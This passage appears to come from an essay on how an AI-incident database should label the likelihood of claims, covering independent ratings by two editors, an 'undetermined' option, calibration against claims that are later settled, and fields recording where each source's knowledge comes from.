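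Words alone would not remove the problem, because readers disagree about what "unlikely" means. A better safeguard is to have two editors rate important claims separately and publish both ratings if they differ. Editors should also be free to write "undetermined" when there is almost no evidence to weigh, as with the agent's "panic". A rating of 50% would suggest that the evidence on each side is about equal.

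Editors could test their labels against claims that later evidence settles. If they rated 20 claims as very likely and 17 turned out to be true, the 85% success rate would fit the label's range of 80–95%. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Many claims about AI incidents will also never be settled, and those that are may be the easier ones.

If a database can't test its ratings, or its editors have little time, it would do better to drop the percentages and keep the fields that record how each source knows what it reports and whether it is independent. Those fields are mostly factual, so two editors are more likely to agree on them. Readers who learn that the agent is the only source for its "panic" can decide how much to believe that claim.
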